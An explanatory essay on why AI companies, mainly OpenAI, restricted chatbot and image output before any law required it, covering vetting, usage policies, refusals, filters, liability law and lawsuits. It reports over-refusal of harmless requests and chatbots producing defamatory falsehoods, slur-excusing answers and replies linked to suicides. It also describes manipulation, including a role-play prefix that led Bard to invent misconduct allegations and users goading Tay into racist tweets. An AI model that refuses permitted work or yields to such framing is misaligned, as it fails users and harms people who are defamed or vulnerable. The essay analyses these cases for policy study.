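# Why AI Firms Restricted Chatbot Content Before Any Regulation Required It

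## What did AI firms restrict before any law required it?

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text a user gives it. An image model draws a picture from a user's written description. Companies began selling access to such models around 2020, and from the start most of them limited what the models would produce. They turned away some customers, listed forbidden subjects in their contracts, trained chatbots to decline certain requests, and ran software that detected banned words and pictures. Much of what they blocked was legal, and no law about AI in the United States or Europe required them to block any of it.

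AI firms may have restricted their chatbots because they feared lawsuits or bad press, or because app stores and payment companies insisted on it. They may have copied the habits of social media companies. Their leaders may have believed the models were dangerous, or hoped that voluntary restrictions would prevent legislation. To judge these explanations, we need to know what the firms did and in what order.

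A content restriction is any rule or technical measure a firm uses to stop its model from producing some kind of text or image. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, left the fullest record of its restrictions. It held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for much of 2019, and afterwards it kept a public log of changes to its rules. A company's account of its own motives deserves some suspicion, but its account of its rules is more reliable because customers had to work under them.

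### Four layers

The outermost layer of restriction was on who could use the model at all. OpenAI (2020) began selling access to its large language model GPT-3 through an API, an interface that let other companies build products on the model. OpenAI kept the model's files on its own computers, and developers had to apply for access.

AI firms also restricted chatbot use through acceptable use policies, the parts of their contracts or licences that list what users may not do with a model. OpenAI's policy, for example, has forbidden political campaigning. Users can still type a forbidden request, but the policy gives the firm grounds to limit or close their accounts, as *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) explains in a comparison of 30 developers' policies.

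Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. A user who asks ChatGPT for pornography is supposed to get an answer like "I can't answer that." Klyman separates the rules for users from the rules for models, and notes that the rules for models usually go further. For example, many developers train their models to be polite but don't forbid users to generate rude text.

The last layer is the content filter, a separate program that checks prompts or outputs and blocks those in banned categories. In August 2022 OpenAI gave developers a free one, the Moderation endpoint, which checks whether a text is sexual, hateful or violent or promotes self-harm. A thread on the company's developer forum, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, describes a general-knowledge chatbot that a developer had built on GPT-3 without a filter. It gave good answers about what to see in Hawaii, but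 when the developer asked whether it was racist to use a certain racist word, it answered that it was not, and it gave the same answer to every variation of the question.

A firm can use any of these layers without the others, and they partly substitute for each other. A firm whose staff vet every customer by hand can use a fairly crude filter, while one that lets anybody sign up has to rely mostly on training and the filter. OpenAI went from vetting customers by hand to letting anybody sign up in about two and a half years.

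### OpenAI's rules for developers, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI opened the API as a private beta on 11 June 2020 and promised to cut off "obviously harmful" uses, naming harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). OpenAI said it was renting out the model instead of publishing the files because sales would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and it could withdraw access from someone who abused it, which is impossible once the files are public.

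Developers who had been given access also needed OpenAI's approval before a finished product could go live. OpenAI revised the announcement in September 2020, so this part may date from then. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI called open-endedness a key factor. It considered applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt especially easy to misuse. Developers could make approval more likely by keeping a human in the loop, capping the length of inputs and outputs, limiting the topics or filtering the results. Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, warned that OpenAI judged every application case by case and that developers could only find out whether theirs would pass by submitting it.

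These rules were hard on anyone building a chatbot. Before the launch, OpenAI had let several companies try the API. VentureBeat listed one of them as Replika, which made a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend, partner or fictional character. But an answer on the developer forum, in *Is it allowed if I use the API*, ruled out open-ended conversational AI because "the risks are too high for people becoming attached." It also mentioned misuse and the danger of a chatbot drifting into medical or legal advice. A permitted chatbot had to have a clear business purpose or definite value to the user.

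In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer asked what the actual danger was, arguing that a character in a game can hardly misinform anyone. An official-sounding reply listed false health information, persuasion to racism, encouragement of self-harm, and incitement to violence. The developer answered that none of these explained the ban on "non-platonic" replies, which looked to the developer like protection against bad PR.

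In 2021, the adventure game AI Dungeon and independent game developer Jason Rohrer's Project December both conflicted with OpenAI's rules. Project December let people customize a chatbot, and one man had made his resemble his dead fiancée. Futurism reported that OpenAI told Rohrer to dilute the project or shut it down. Rohrer posted OpenAI's email on 1 September 2021, with a remark about "unimaginative, uncurious people" that NDTV reproduced.

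By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and according to VentureBeat the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day. Reviewing products by hand must have become expensive at that size, though this is not the reason OpenAI gave for what it did next. On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) abolished the waiting list and credited progress with its safeguards. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) dates a new section of "content guidelines" to three days earlier. Until then the rules had mostly concerned kinds of product; in February 2021, for instance, OpenAI had made clear that it would not allow tweet generators. Now there was also a list of nine kinds of content that nobody could knowingly generate:

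- hate based on identity
- harassment
- the promotion or glorification of violence
- self-harm, including depictions of it
- adult content, meaning anything intended to arouse, with an exception for sex education and wellness
- political content, meaning attempts to influence the political process
- spam
- deception
- malware

Some of these categories are very broad. The political category, as worded, covers both a foreign propaganda campaign and a leaflet for a town council candidate. OpenAI said it restricted adult content because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

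In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI also asked users to check each output by hand before posting it, label it as AI-generated in a way nobody could miss, and not share anything that "may offend others."

These restrictions did not fit the misuse that occurred very well, judging by OpenAI's March 2022 review, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*. The company had expected political disinformation and, from its code-writing model Codex, malware. It had capped the length of outputs because the people behind earlier influence campaigns wrote long articles, but a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, and the examples it gave were spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. The first restrictions were therefore based largely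 on forecasts that proved partly wrong, which counts against the theory that OpenAI was only reacting to incidents when it made these early rules.

From 25 October 2022, according to OpenAI's change log, developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an app, and from 9 November they no longer had to register apps at all. OpenAI would instead use automated and manual methods to look for violations afterwards. It released ChatGPT three weeks later.

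### What ChatGPT refused

ChatGPT was an open-ended chatbot, much like the ones OpenAI had told its customers not to build. There was no outside developer to vet, so OpenAI was left with training and filtering to restrict what the chatbot produced.

According to OpenAI (2022), the training went roughly as follows. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model to score replies. Finally, it adjusted the chatbot to favour replies that scored well. If trainers consistently rank a polite refusal above instructions for making a bomb, the chatbot learns to refuse such requests, and probably some harmless ones that look similar.

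The raters worked from written guidelines. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives examples of both strict rules, such as not completing requests for illegal content, and looser guidance, such as avoiding a position on controversial topics. Since nobody can write a rule for every question, the model has to generalize from the cases it has seen. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT sometimes answered requests it should have declined and sometimes declined harmless ones, an error known as over-refusal. OpenAI also ran its Moderation tool alongside the chatbot to warn about or block unsafe content, and told users at launch that the tool would miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content.

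OpenAI published part of its guidelines for ChatGPT in February 2023, and *I can't answer that* (Kopytoff, 2023) described them in *Fortune*. ChatGPT was to decline requests for content that promotes hate against a protected group or glorifies violence. On "culture war" subjects such as abortion and transgender rights, it was meant to describe people's views without judging one group good or bad. It could give a user an argument for burning more fossil fuels. It could also describe what historical people and movements had argued in favor of genocide or terrorism, but it could not argue for either in its own voice.

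The document is dated July 2022 and was updated in December. OpenAI therefore had written guidance for its raters months before the public could use ChatGPT or post embarrassing screenshots of it. The December update, however, drew on what the company had learned from the launch.

### Stricter rules for pictures

OpenAI was even more cautious with its image model, DALL·E 2, which it showed to a small group of trusted users in April 2022 and opened as a beta in July. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* (2022), the company removed the most explicit material from the training data to limit the model's exposure to violent, hateful or sexual images. Filters checked prompts and uploaded images. OpenAI also rejected attempts to create the likeness of a public figure and uploads containing realistic faces.

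*DALL·E 2 Prompt Engineering Guide* (rendo1 and luc, 2022), a fan-made handbook, reproduces OpenAI's content policy from that year. Users were not to create, upload or share images that were "not G-rated or that could cause harm." G is the American film rating for all ages. Of the eleven categories that followed, eight matched the text rules of 2021. Malware was gone, and OpenAI had added illegal activity, health, and "shocking" content, which meant bodily fluids, obscene gestures and the like. Existing categories had also expanded. The political rule for text concerned attempts to influence politics, while the one for images named politicians, ballot boxes and protests. The health rule excluded pictures of people who were ill. No American or European legislature has ever considered banning drawings of people with minor illnesses, and it's hard to believe that OpenAI's lawyers were worried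 about such a ban.

Few violations of these rules were recorded. In May, Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made over three million images. The system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flagged as violations. Even if users had downloaded every image, that would be fewer than 1,500 flags and about 450 violations. These figures exclude requests that the filters blocked, some of which were harmless. For example, a writer for the Mozilla Foundation asked for a picture of the model's "feelings for environmental degradation" and got a notice that the request might break the content policy.

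### Rivals with a lighter hand

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released Jurassic-1, a competitor to GPT-3, in August 2021, while OpenAI still had its waiting list. Anyone could sign up and experiment, and AI21 Labs advertised this: "Unlike OpenAI's GPT-3, this approach is open to everyone."

AI21 Labs' *Responsible use*, in a copy from August 2024 that may differ from the rules at launch, bans illegal activity, harassment, fraud, spam, misinformation, promoting self-harm and glorifying violence. The list largely overlaps with OpenAI's, but it omits lawful adult content and political campaigning, and developers who follow the rules can launch without further approval. AI21 used other rules to address open-ended use. At least 60 characters of each prompt had to come from the developer rather than the user, unless the developer was using a custom model. No program could automatically post text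 where more than 100 people might see it. Applications with over 100 monthly users had to give them a way to report harmful text.

The contrast was sharper among image models. In August 2022 Stability AI, a start-up, gave about a thousand researchers the code for Stable Diffusion, an image model much like DALL·E 2, and planned a public release within weeks. The model lacked the filters that kept OpenAI's system from drawing public figures or "excessively toxic" content, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Stable Diffusion became an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run without its maker's direct supervision. Klyman found in 2024 that Stability had an acceptable use policy, but the company had no way to cut off a user who ignored it.

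### What "before regulation" means

These firms acted before regulation only in a limited sense, because many existing laws already applied to them. Child sexual abuse material was illegal in both the US and Europe, people could sue for defamation, consumer protection agencies could pursue deceptive business practices, and the EU's data protection regulation had been in force since 2018. But it was unclear how far these laws applied to a chatbot's output. In 2019, Texas and California also passed laws against deceptive election deepfakes, but these targeted the people who made or spread a fake, not the developers of general-purpose models.

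When AI firms began restricting chatbot content, no AI statute told developers which texts or images their models must not produce. The EU's AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Even then, the law required less than the firms were already doing. Under the Act, developers must disclose their acceptable use policies to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build on their models. In 2023, American firms had made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included publishing which uses of a model were appropriate and which were not. Klyman points out that neither the Act nor the commitments obliged a firm to enforce its policy or to include any particular restriction in it. The Act does separately prohibit certain practices, such as social scoring, regardless of a firm's policy.

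China is the exception. In July 2023, its government adopted Interim Measures for generative AI services, which require providers to stop users from doing anything illegal with the service by warning them, limiting functions or cutting them off. Guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, including subverting state power and spreading "false and harmful information." A refusal by Baidu's or DeepSeek's chatbot today is therefore poor evidence of what a firm does voluntarily.

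AI firms may have expected regulation before any law required them to restrict content. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, seven months before OpenAI wrote its nine categories.

### Telling motives apart

OpenAI gave a safety reason for almost everything described above. It may have been sincere, but a firm worried about its reputation or a lawsuit would have written much the same blog posts, so better evidence of its motives has to come from sources its press office doesn't control.

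Timing can help show why a firm adopted a rule. A rule cannot be a response to a scandal that came later, and one that appears just before a law takes effect probably has something to do with that law. On 29 January 2025, OpenAI revised its policies "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws." The AI Act's first prohibitions applied from 2 February. OpenAI's present policy forbids social scoring, inferring people's emotions at work or school, and predicting crimes from profiling alone, all of which the Act also prohibits. The timing and the overlap both point to compliance, and the 2021 guidelines show no similar sign of it. Timing is less useful for identifying rules made out of fear, because a firm can fear something that never happens.

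The content a firm restricted also suggests why it acted. A firm worried mainly about lawsuits should be strict about defamation, copyright and medical advice, and relaxed about lawful pornography. A firm worried about bad publicity should focus on slurs, sex and images of famous people. A firm worried about large-scale harm should put malware and mass disinformation near the top. OpenAI's nine categories include some content that fits each of the last two motives, but surprisingly little that fits the first. They don't list defamation or copyright, although a general ban on unlawful use elsewhere in a contract would cover both.

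The remaining test is whether other firms did without the restriction. AI21 and Stability sold to many of the same customers as OpenAI, under much the same laws, but AI21 didn't require pre-approval and Stability didn't require filters. The law therefore can't have required OpenAI to do either. The comparison is rough, because a small company trying to win customers from a famous one has less to lose from a scandal and more to gain from being permissive. The difference in rules may reflect that position more than any difference in belief.

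## How much legal risk did a chatbot's words carry?

The prospect of lawsuits can lead a firm to restrict a product even when no law requires it. A chatbot could easily draw lawsuits by giving medical advice, accusing strangers of crimes or talking to suicidal teenagers. When OpenAI wrote its first rules, it was unclear whether such lawsuits could succeed. That depended on a 1996 statute about liability for other people's words, and on older legal doctrines that assume the speaker has a mind.

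### Why Congress protected services that moderate

In the early 1990s, American courts had to decide how to treat online services that carried their customers' messages. Defamation law, which lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation, distinguishes publishers from distributors. A newspaper is responsible for what it prints, while a bookshop is responsible only if it knew or should have known about the defamatory text. In 1991 a federal judge in New York rejected a defamation claim against CompuServe, comparing the online service, which didn't review what it carried, to a bookshop.

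Its rival Prodigy presented itself as a service for families. It had content guidelines, software that screened messages for offensive words, and "board leaders" who enforced the rules. In October 1994 an anonymous user wrote on a Prodigy bulletin board that Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, had committed fraud in a share offering. The brokerage sued. In 1995 a New York judge held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had chosen to control what appeared on its boards, which meant it would have faced less legal risk if it had not moderated them at all.

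Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to remove that penalty, and Congress passed it in 1996. Under its best-known provision, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider." Someone defamed in a Facebook post can therefore sue the author, but generally not Facebook. Another provision protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable," even if the material is legal. A service can moderate a lot or not at all without becoming responsible for what it leaves up. Section 230 does not protect services from federal criminal charges or copyright claims.

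### Who provides a chatbot's text?

The protection covers only information provided by "another" party. A user who posts a false claim on a social network has provided that information, but when ChatGPT makes a false claim in answer to a question, the user has provided only the question. The statute defines a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information, and the company that trained the model fits that definition fairly well.

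According to *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, a 2023 paper by Stanford computer scientists Henderson and Hashimoto and law professor Lemley, the legal risk depends on how the system works. A program that only quotes websites resembles a search engine, and courts have generally protected search engines, including the automatic snippets that Google shows under its results. A program that paraphrases the web pages it finds is a harder case, because it can add claims that none of the pages contains. A plain language model such as the original GPT-3 composes new text and will often get no protection. The maker's position may be weaker still if it has hired people to write sample answers, as OpenAI did to train ChatGPT, because it then looks like a company writing for its own website.

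Some influential people had already spoken against immunity. In February 2023 the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, in which the family of a woman killed by terrorists in Paris argued that YouTube was liable for recommending Islamic State videos. Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that "artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today," and that such content goes beyond choosing or digesting what others wrote and "is not protected." Gorsuch was thinking aloud, and the Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230. In March, Cox and Wyden told the *Washington Post* that their law did not cover chatbots. In May, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Section 230 wasn't the right framework for AI. When Senator Josh Hawley suggested letting people sue AI companies, Altman asked whether they couldn't already do so.

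Jess Miers, a lawyer who writes about online speech, disagreed, arguing that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT and similar tools. In June 2023, two senators introduced a bill to exclude AI from that protection, and Henderson and colleagues took the bill as a sign that it wasn't certain the law already excluded AI.

This debate took place in 2023. In 2020 and 2021, OpenAI's lawyers had no ruling on language models to rely on, and a careful lawyer would probably have told the company not to count on immunity.

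### What a plaintiff would have to prove

A company without immunity can still win, because the person suing has to show that it broke a legal rule. Henderson and colleagues doubted that many plaintiffs could. They started from red teaming, the practice of trying to provoke harmful answers from a model in order to fix them, and asked which of those answers could make a company liable. They looked at three kinds of speech.

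One kind of risky answer helps somebody commit a crime. The best-known American case concerns *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that a murderer used to kill three people. In 1997 an appeals court let a suit against the publisher go ahead, but the publisher had conceded that it intended to assist criminals, which an AI company is unlikely to do. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub, although the plaintiffs argued that the companies knew the group had accounts. By these standards, a company probably isn't liable for aiding a crime even if it knows in general that its chatbot sometimes gives criminals useful advice. The most likely exception would be a company that told its trainers to reward helpful answers to every request, including criminal ones.

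They also considered speech that leads to death or injury. By 2023 a Belgian widow had blamed a chatbot named Eliza for her husband's suicide, and Amazon's Alexa had suggested that a ten-year-old who wanted a challenge touch a coin to a half-inserted plug. A Massachusetts court had convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter for urging her boyfriend to kill himself. But it is hard to prove that words caused a death, and American courts have been reluctant to make publishers pay for honest mistakes. One court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopaedia wasn't liable for presenting a deadly species as edible.

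Defamation seemed the most immediate problem, because language models invent facts. ChatGPT falsely told users that a court had found Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Legally, a chatbot "publishes" such a claim as soon as it gives it to anyone other than the person concerned. If a user asks for a story about a robbery committed by Brian Lee, the answer is fiction, but if the user asks what crimes Brian Lee has committed, the answer is a statement of fact. Henderson and colleagues didn't expect disclaimers to help companies much. ChatGPT warned users about errors, but a lawyer still relied on it and cited nonexistent cases in court.

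In most of these situations the plaintiff must also prove something about the defendant's state of mind. A public figure suing for defamation has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A private person has to show at least negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Aiding a crime usually requires knowledge or intent. A language model has no intentions, so a court has to look at the company. Nobody there decided to say anything about Brian Lee. The company knows in general that its model makes things up about people, but courts have often required more specific knowledge. In copyright cases against video sites, for example, they have required knowledge of particular infringements.

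Henderson and colleagues therefore thought AI companies were unlikely to have to pay for their models' falsehoods, which troubled them. They proposed dropping the state-of-mind requirement for AI and asking instead whether the company had followed standard practices for reducing the risk.

If they were right, OpenAI had only moderate reason to fear lawsuits in 2021. But they largely left out product liability, the law that holds makers responsible for harm caused by defective products, because other scholars had covered it. They noted in passing that courts had not applied it to pure speech. Bereaved families later based their cases on product liability.

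### The penalty for intervening

Fear of lawsuits doesn't necessarily lead a firm to restrict more. Henderson and colleagues concluded that "AI companies that put their head in the sand may be immune," while companies that try to improve their models may lose that immunity. Section 230 might protect a system that repeats a website's encouragement of suicide word for word. If the system's maker trains it to write something better, the new text is arguably the maker's own, and the maker may be liable for any harmful text the system still produces.

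Intervening can also help a plaintiff prove what the company knew, because a company that keeps correcting a certain kind of falsehood plainly knows that its model produces it. Prodigy had faced the same problem of intervention increasing liability, which Section 230 was supposed to end. The three proposed reading the law's protection for good-faith removal broadly, so that efforts to clean up a model would not increase its maker's liability. They admitted that courts might not extend that protection to every kind of generative model.

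OpenAI hired people to write and rank answers and gave them written guidelines. In March 2023 it published a report on its GPT-4 model that listed dangerous requests an early version had answered, including one for ways to kill as many people as possible with one dollar. A plaintiff's lawyer could use all of this to show what the company knew, which counts against the theory that fear of lawsuits produced the restrictions. However, OpenAI's lawyers could use the same report to show that the company had looked for problems and worked on them.

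The argument is weaker than it seems, because a passive firm keeps its immunity only when it passes on other people's words, and GPT-3 mostly composed its own. OpenAI therefore had little immunity to lose by training the model to refuse. The dilemma is more serious for a search company deciding whether to turn its results into prose.

Negligence law also gives firms a reason to intervene. A company that has taken reasonable care has a defence, and testing, refusals and filters are evidence of care. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged this incentive. Courts also treat common practice in an industry as evidence of what is reasonable, so once the leading firms had content filters, a competitor without one would look careless. This could help explain why restrictions spread, but it explains less about OpenAI's decisions in 2020, when there was hardly any industry practice to follow.

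### Which came first?

OpenAI began vetting customers in 2020, listed nine forbidden kinds of content in November 2021, and had written guidelines for ChatGPT's raters by July 2022. Henderson and colleagues' table of related cases includes only two American suits over a chatbot's output, *Walters v. OpenAI* and *Battle v. Microsoft*, both defamation cases from the summer of 2023. So no lawsuit over chatbot output can have prompted the early restrictions, though the prospect of one could have.

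The content of the restrictions is better evidence than their dates. Defamation was among the clearest legal dangers, but firms guarded against it poorly. In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard declined to say what Peter Henderson, one of the paper's authors, was accused of. When the same question began with "Be a great private investigator," Bard made detailed, false allegations of academic misconduct, including invented quotations. Meanwhile, OpenAI had restricted hateful text and lawful pornography since 2021, although a user could rarely have won a lawsuit over either.

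Software recognizes pornography more easily than lies, but a firm that greatly feared defamation suits could still have used a crude solution. Henderson and colleagues point out that programs can tell positive from negative statements with over 97% accuracy on a popular test, so a firm could train its model to say only nice things about people. Such a chatbot would leave out the crimes of historical figures. How ChatGPT and Bard behaved in 2023 shows that their makers had not gone that far.

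Restrictions that follow from a legal threat tend to be much narrower. In April 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was preparing to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely said he was convicted for his part in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to write certain names, including "Brian Hood".

### Laws that applied from the start

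Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case in which the law gave firms a reason to restrict their models. American federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute or possess sexual images of children. Since 2003 this has included computer-generated pictures that an ordinary viewer could not tell from photographs of a real child, and obscene drawings can also be illegal. A 2011 EU directive covers realistic images too. American online services must report apparent abuse material they discover to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, though they have no general duty to search for it.

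A prosecutor would still have to prove that a company acted knowingly, which is easier if the company ignored warnings than if it tried to block the material. This gives firms good legal reasons to restrict this kind of content.

The federal statutes on child sexual abuse material cover pictures but not written stories, though obscenity law can apply to those. A firm following the criminal law would therefore be stricter with an image model than with a text model. OpenAI was, though many of the pictures it excluded were legal.

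A European regulator used general data protection law against a chatbot before the AI Act existed. On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It found that Replika had no effective age check and could give children sexually inappropriate replies, and it worried about the effect on emotionally fragile people. It also considered Luka's legal basis for using the data, a contract with its users, invalid because children cannot make such a contract under Italian law.

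Within days, Replika users, including many outside Italy, found that their chatbots no longer took part in erotic role-play. The timing suggests that the order mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, because it applied only in Italy and Luka could have blocked Italian users or checked their ages instead. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million.

At the end of March 2023 the same authority restricted ChatGPT, also on data protection grounds. OpenAI restored the service in Italy about a month later, after adding privacy information and an age check. These orders show that a regulator could act against a chatbot without an AI law. They don't explain OpenAI's 2021 content rules, which came earlier and have little to do with personal data.

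### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host who talks about gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely described it as accusing Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights organization.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The judge held that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had warned about errors and the journalist had quickly established that the claim was false. Disclaimers therefore helped OpenAI more than Henderson and colleagues had expected. The judge also found no proof of negligence, because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. Nor was there proof that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, or that Walters had suffered any damage.

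OpenAI's precautions helped it win. That fits the view that reasonable care protects a firm, and suggests that the fear of being punished for intervening was somewhat exaggerated, at least in defamation. But a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, and Walters was a weak plaintiff because the one person who read the claim had not believed it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with companion chatbots from Character.AI. That October she sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, in federal court in Florida. In a memorandum attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful death suit against an AI company.

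Garcia's claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, but her ruling was narrower than that headline suggests. She declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech, and she allowed the product claims only where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

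The judge also let the case against Google proceed. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, reported that the judge found sufficient allegations that Google had significantly helped Character.AI and knew about the dangers. That was a new kind of risk for any company that finances or supplies a chatbot maker.

In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. No jury heard the case, and Conway's ruling decided only which claims could go forward.

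### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They argued that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Intervening is risky here in another way, because a firm that blocks one kind of content has shown that it could have blocked other kinds.

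OpenAI answered the family's complaint in November. It blamed Adam Raine's death on "misuse" and pointed to its user agreement, IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports. The agreement barred teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, and barred all users from bypassing its safeguards or using it for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Raine more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

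This defence is some evidence for the liability theory. A ban in a contract costs a firm almost nothing and gives its lawyers an argument later, even if nobody enforces the ban. That may be one reason acceptable use policies are so broad. The theory doesn't explain refusals and filters nearly as well, because those are expensive to build and annoy customers.

OpenAI also argued that Section 230 barred the family's claims. Two and a half years earlier, Altman had told senators that Section 230 was not the right framework. Defence lawyers tend to raise every argument they have, so the argument is weak evidence of what the company believed when it wrote its rules.

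The Raine family's strict liability claim may matter most. OpenAI can defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that it was careful, but under strict liability a careful maker can still lose if its product was defective. The Raines say that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. However, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically treated software as a service rather than a product. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), calling a chatbot a product would also bring in established rules on design defects and missing warnings and, in some cases, punitive damages.

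No court has settled this question for ChatGPT. On 3 February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, including one by the Raine family, who opposed coordination. The order temporarily stopped any further challenge to the legal basis of the claims. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the group had grown to 33 suits by December, and OpenAI was still arguing that ChatGPT is a service while the families argued that it is a product. The Raine case was still pending.

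### From private suits to state prosecutors

Other plaintiffs have sued over violence against third parties. A widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument about what OpenAI could have known raises the state-of-mind problem again, this time in a real case. In a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to pause the case while a related state case continued, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That decision was procedural and didn't address who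 was responsible.

State governments also sued OpenAI in 2026, starting with Florida in June. Eight more state attorneys general filed suits on 14 October, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares to earlier cases against Meta. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They cite the age rating OpenAI gave its app and complain that some of the company's safeguards are easy to get around.

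A deception claim of this kind avoids much of the argument over who wrote the chatbot's words, because OpenAI wrote its own advertising. Such claims also make it risky for a company to advertise a restriction that doesn't work well. Prodigy faced a similar problem in 1995, when the judge who ruled against it noted that the company had publicly promised to control what appeared on its boards.

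## How much did fear of bad publicity matter?

When OpenAI wrote its first rules, it could learn from a famous scandal, though not from any lawsuits over a chatbot's words. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot meant to learn from its conversations with people on Twitter. Users got it to call for a race war, suggest that Hitler was right and tweet "Jews did 9/11." Microsoft took it down in less than a day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023).

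That Friday, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, said the company was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets," as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). In the apology, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users but accepted responsibility for not foreseeing it. That December, Microsoft launched another chatbot, Zo, which it had designed to avoid politics and religion.

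### From a screenshot to a corporate problem

The public attributes a chatbot's words to its maker immediately, though courts may need years to decide whether to do the same. Microsoft had to apologize for what its chatbot Tay posted, even though Twitter users had supplied the ideas.

Screenshots add to the risk of bad publicity. A screenshot can show an offensive reply without the many attempts it may have taken to get it, and anyone can post it within seconds. Hardly anyone posts the dull replies, so people who have never used the chatbot judge it by its worst ones.

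Investors may react to bad publicity. On 8 February 2023, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell after the first advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope. *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) gave the cost in its headline. But Microsoft had presented its AI search engine the day before, and investors may have worried more about Google falling behind than about the error. Content restrictions would not have caught the error in any case.

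Employees can react too. In 2018, Google staff protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and the company dropped the project. OpenAI's investors and staff later objected to its plans for an adult mode in ChatGPT. Business customers have reason to care, since a model's insults would appear under their brand, but there is less evidence of how they reacted. Early chatbots carried no advertising, so AI firms did not face the advertiser boycotts that had troubled social media companies.

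The most direct evidence is in the Philadelphia Inquirer's article, which draws on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta. Some people at Google were frustrated because they believed fear of bad publicity kept its best technology from becoming a product. At Meta, researchers had to explain before publishing how people might misinterpret their work, and PR staff reviewed some projects. Some of these sources were anonymous, and an engineer whose project has stalled may describe a serious objection about bias as a worry about PR. Still, a company doesn't usually ask PR staff to review research unless it is worried about publicity.

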